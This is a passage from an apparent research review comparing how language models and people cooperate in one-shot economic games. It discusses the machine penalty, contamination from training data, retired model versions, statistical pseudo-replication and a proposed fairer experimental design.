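The 13-point drop in the American prisoner's dilemma is borderline significant. Karpus and colleagues report p = 0.028 from a one-sided test they had planned in advance, but a two-sided test would give about 0.055. The American result in the trust game is much clearer. The second mover in that game chose after the partner had cooperated, so fear of being exploited can't explain why Americans were less generous to the AI. They also felt little guilt about exploiting it, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

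For a model that has to play with "another agent", the right human baseline might therefore be people who play with a machine. Lowering the estimates for Pal and colleagues' payoffs by 13 points would give 18% to 28%. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, which never cooperated, would still be below that range, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16% would be close to it.

The penalty also depends on how the machine behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,152 people in which language-model agents were given a selfish, cooperative or fair character. People met a new partner in each of ten rounds and exchanged messages before choosing. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but less often with selfish or cooperative agents. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, while the fair agents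 occasionally broke their promises. *Playing Against the Machine* also reports that 126 people who could chat with GPT-5.2 began a repeated game about as cooperatively as people do with each other. Both experiments allowed conversation, so the machine penalty might reappear in a one-shot game without it.

Models may also cooperate at different rates with people and machines. In the first round of Engel and colleagues' neutral game, GPT-4 cooperated over 90% of the time when the prompt mentioned another participant, but only about 70% when it specified a human. However, the two experiments took place at different times.

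### Familiar games in the training data

If a model's training text included the prisoner's dilemma, the model may reproduce an answer from that text instead of responding to the rules, a problem known as contamination. It is hard to predict whether this makes a model cooperate more or less, because textbooks explain why defection is the dominant strategy, while research papers report that many people cooperate. The training text of newer models may also include studies of how older models played.

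Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, warn that models are more likely to repeat memorised answers when tested on fixed, classic games. They built a test of eight games whose settings researchers can change. GPT-3.5's results held up well across repeated runs, temperatures and prompt templates, but less well when the game settings changed. This could be because the model had memorised answers or because the new settings were harder.

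Researchers have rarely tested for contamination directly. GPT-4o named a repeated dilemma from an unlabelled description and kept using familiar payoffs after researchers flipped the matrix, so recognition can affect play. But a human-like result doesn't have to come from memory. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe a test based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. The test used a new scenario about sleepiness and driving, so that an early OpenAI model couldn't repeat descriptions of the original. The model still obeyed 75% of the time, compared with 65% of people in the original experiment.

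Researchers could disguise the prisoner's dilemma in a similar way by rescaling its payoffs. Multiplying the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 17 and adding 6 gives 91, 57, 23 and 6, which are unlikely to appear in a textbook. K is still 0.40, and the gains from defecting keep the same proportions. People would also have to play both versions, because the lowest payoff is no longer zero and that alone could change their choices. If only the model's cooperation rate changed, the model was probably responding to the familiar numbers.

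### Short answers and missing ones

When researchers discard unusable replies, the range of possible cooperation rates is as wide as the share of replies discarded. That range is 28 percentage points for GPT-3.5 in Brookins and DeBacker's study, but only about 3 points for GPT-4o in Lu, Dhanda and colleagues' experiment, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

Studies of people exclude far more participants than studies of models do. Of the 1,163 people who logged in to the Japanese experiment by Karpus and colleagues, 217 failed the comprehension test, 346 left early or found no partner, and 600 finished. Researchers usually don't give models a comprehension test, so the answers of a model that misreads the payoffs stay in the data.

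Requiring one-letter answers from models is another difference from human experiments, where people can usually think before they click. Asking a model to explain its choice is closer to the human procedure, but it can also lower cooperation sharply, as it did for GPT-4o. Because the answer format can affect the result, a study should report results for both.

### Versions that disappear

If a company withdraws a model version, outsiders can no longer query it. They can still check the arithmetic using the saved answers, but they can't swap the letters, add a second wording or test whether the model understood the payoffs.

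Later versions of a model are poor substitutes for earlier ones. Huang and colleagues scored three versions of GPT-3.5 on games in which ten copies of the model played for 20 rounds. In the two games shown here, a higher score means more selfish play. In the diner's dilemma, friends split a restaurant bill equally, so each is better off ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one.

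| GPT-3.5 version | Public goods game | Diner's dilemma | All eight games |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 42.7 |
| November 2023 | 43.5 | 1.4 | 45.1 |
| January 2024 | 38.9 | 2.8 | 44.4 |

Between June and November 2023, the model became more selfish in one game and far less selfish in the other, while its overall score barely changed. A new version can therefore cooperate more or less often than the old one even if its benchmark score is the same.

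Studies of open models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the files. Commercial models are harder to preserve but matter more to people who want to know how the most widely used chatbots behave.

### Why 400 queries are not 400 subjects

*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* counts its model runs as the equivalent of 450 human participants. Polachek and colleagues are rightly more cautious, putting "subjects" in quotation marks when they describe their 400 queries per model.

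Giving a model the same prompt 400 times is more like asking one person 400 times than asking 400 people. People differ in age, experience, generosity and how they read the instructions, so a good sample of them supports conclusions about people who did not take part. At a temperature of zero, 400 identical queries provide little more information than one.

To learn how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma in general, a researcher has to vary the conditions she wants to generalise over, starting with the wording. In an invented example, a model receives four wordings of the same game, 400 times each, and cooperates 80%, 65%, 40% and 25% of the time, for a mean of 52.5%.

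If she treats the 1,600 answers as 1,600 subjects, she gets a standard error of

√(0.525 × 0.475 / 1,600) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

and a 95% interval of about 50% to 55%. This looks precise enough to show that the model cooperates more than people who do so 37% of the time.

But the four wordings are her real sample. Their rates differ from the mean by 27.5, 12.5, −12.5 and −27.5 points, so

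- standard deviation = √((27.5² + 12.5² + 12.5² + 27.5²) / 3) = 24.7 points
- standard error = 24.7 / √4 = 12.3 points

With only four wordings, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, from about 13% to 92%. Sending each wording 40,000 times would leave the interval almost unchanged. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 25 wordings with the same spread. Even then, the calculation assumes that the wordings resemble a random sample of reasonable ones, and researchers rarely choose them that way.

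She can reduce the error by giving the same wordings to people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they cooperate 55%, 45%, 35% and 25% of the time. The model's lead is then 25, 20, 5 and 0 points, with a mean of 12.5 and a standard error of about 6. That is half the earlier error, because some wordings raise or lower both rates. The interval for the lead still runs from about −6 to +31 points, so four wordings are too few to tell whether this model cooperates more than people.

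### Why did so many models cooperate?

One explanation is that models learned to cooperate from text written by people. In SAFE's *Artificial intelligence GPT behaves more cooperatively than humans in decision making situations*, Kevin Bauer asks whether models have absorbed human values this way. But a model that imitated people accurately would cooperate as often as they do, and GPT-4 cooperated far more often. The explanation works only if the text overstates how often people cooperate, perhaps because people write about kindness more often than they act kindly. The models' overly optimistic forecasts would fit that.

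Li and Shirado suggest instead that training on human feedback rewards considerate answers. Affonso cites experiments on moral decisions in which such training strengthened a model's omission bias, a preference for harmful inaction over equally harmful action. The bias was 45 points, compared with 5 in people, so this training can move a model away from human behaviour. But training a model to be helpful isn't enough by itself to make it cooperate with a stranger. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are also trained assistants, and they never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' one-shot game.

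The third explanation is that the models prefer a larger total payoff. In an early study described by Cera Palatsi and colleagues, a GPT-3 model without special instructions consistently chose the options with the largest total. To match people's choices, the researchers needed a mixture of 52% selfish agents, 32% concerned with the total and 15% averse to inequality. GPT-4o's behaviour in the sequential games counts against this explanation, because the model usually cooperated even when defecting would have raised the total. The explanation also doesn't show where the preference came from.

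Nobody has tested which stage of training caused the high one-shot cooperation rates. Developers of open models often release one version trained only to predict text and another trained further to follow instructions. The text would be the likelier source if the first version already cooperated 90% of the time, and the later training would be if only the second did. Liu, Du and colleagues compared such pairs, but they used 200-round games and were studying the effect of memory. A researcher running a one-shot version should compare the probabilities each model assigns to the two answers, because models trained only on text often don't answer in the required format.

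The experiments that added reasoning steps, fine-tuned the model or reworded the prompt provide causal evidence about what can raise or lower a model's cooperation, but not about why it was high to begin with.

### A fairer test

A fair comparison would give people and models instructions that both can follow, with the same examples and comprehension questions. The model would answer the questions in a separate conversation, so that answering them doesn't influence its choice in the game. Each person would play only one game, and each query to the model would contain only one. The instructions would state clearly that the players won't meet again and that nobody will learn what they chose.

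The researcher would write at least a dozen wordings and give them all to both the people and the models, randomising the names and order of the options. She would use several sets of payoffs, with high and low values of K and with both familiar and disguised numbers. Half the people would play for real money and half for imaginary money, to measure how much payment matters.

People and models would need the same description of their partner. If the partner is described as a person, the researcher can make that true by matching the model's choice with a real participant's and paying the participant based on the outcome. In a second condition, people and models would be told that they are playing with an AI system. Comparing the two conditions would show whether models, like people, cooperate less with a machine than with a person.

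The main condition would need 600 people, 50 for each of 12 wordings. Paying them at the rates in the American study that Karpus and colleagues used, 50 cents for taking part and at most two dollars in winnings, would cost no more than $1,500 before fees. If the true gap between model and people varied across wordings by about 12 points, as in the invented example, the average gap would have a standard error of about 4 points and a margin of error of about 9. That is precise enough to confirm a lead of 28 points but not one of 5.

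For the models, the researcher would record the dated version, the temperature and every reply, including the unusable ones. She would collect one-letter answers and reasoned answers as separate conditions, and decide which condition provides the main result before seeing any data. At least one of the models should be open-weight, so that others can run exactly the same model years later to check the result.
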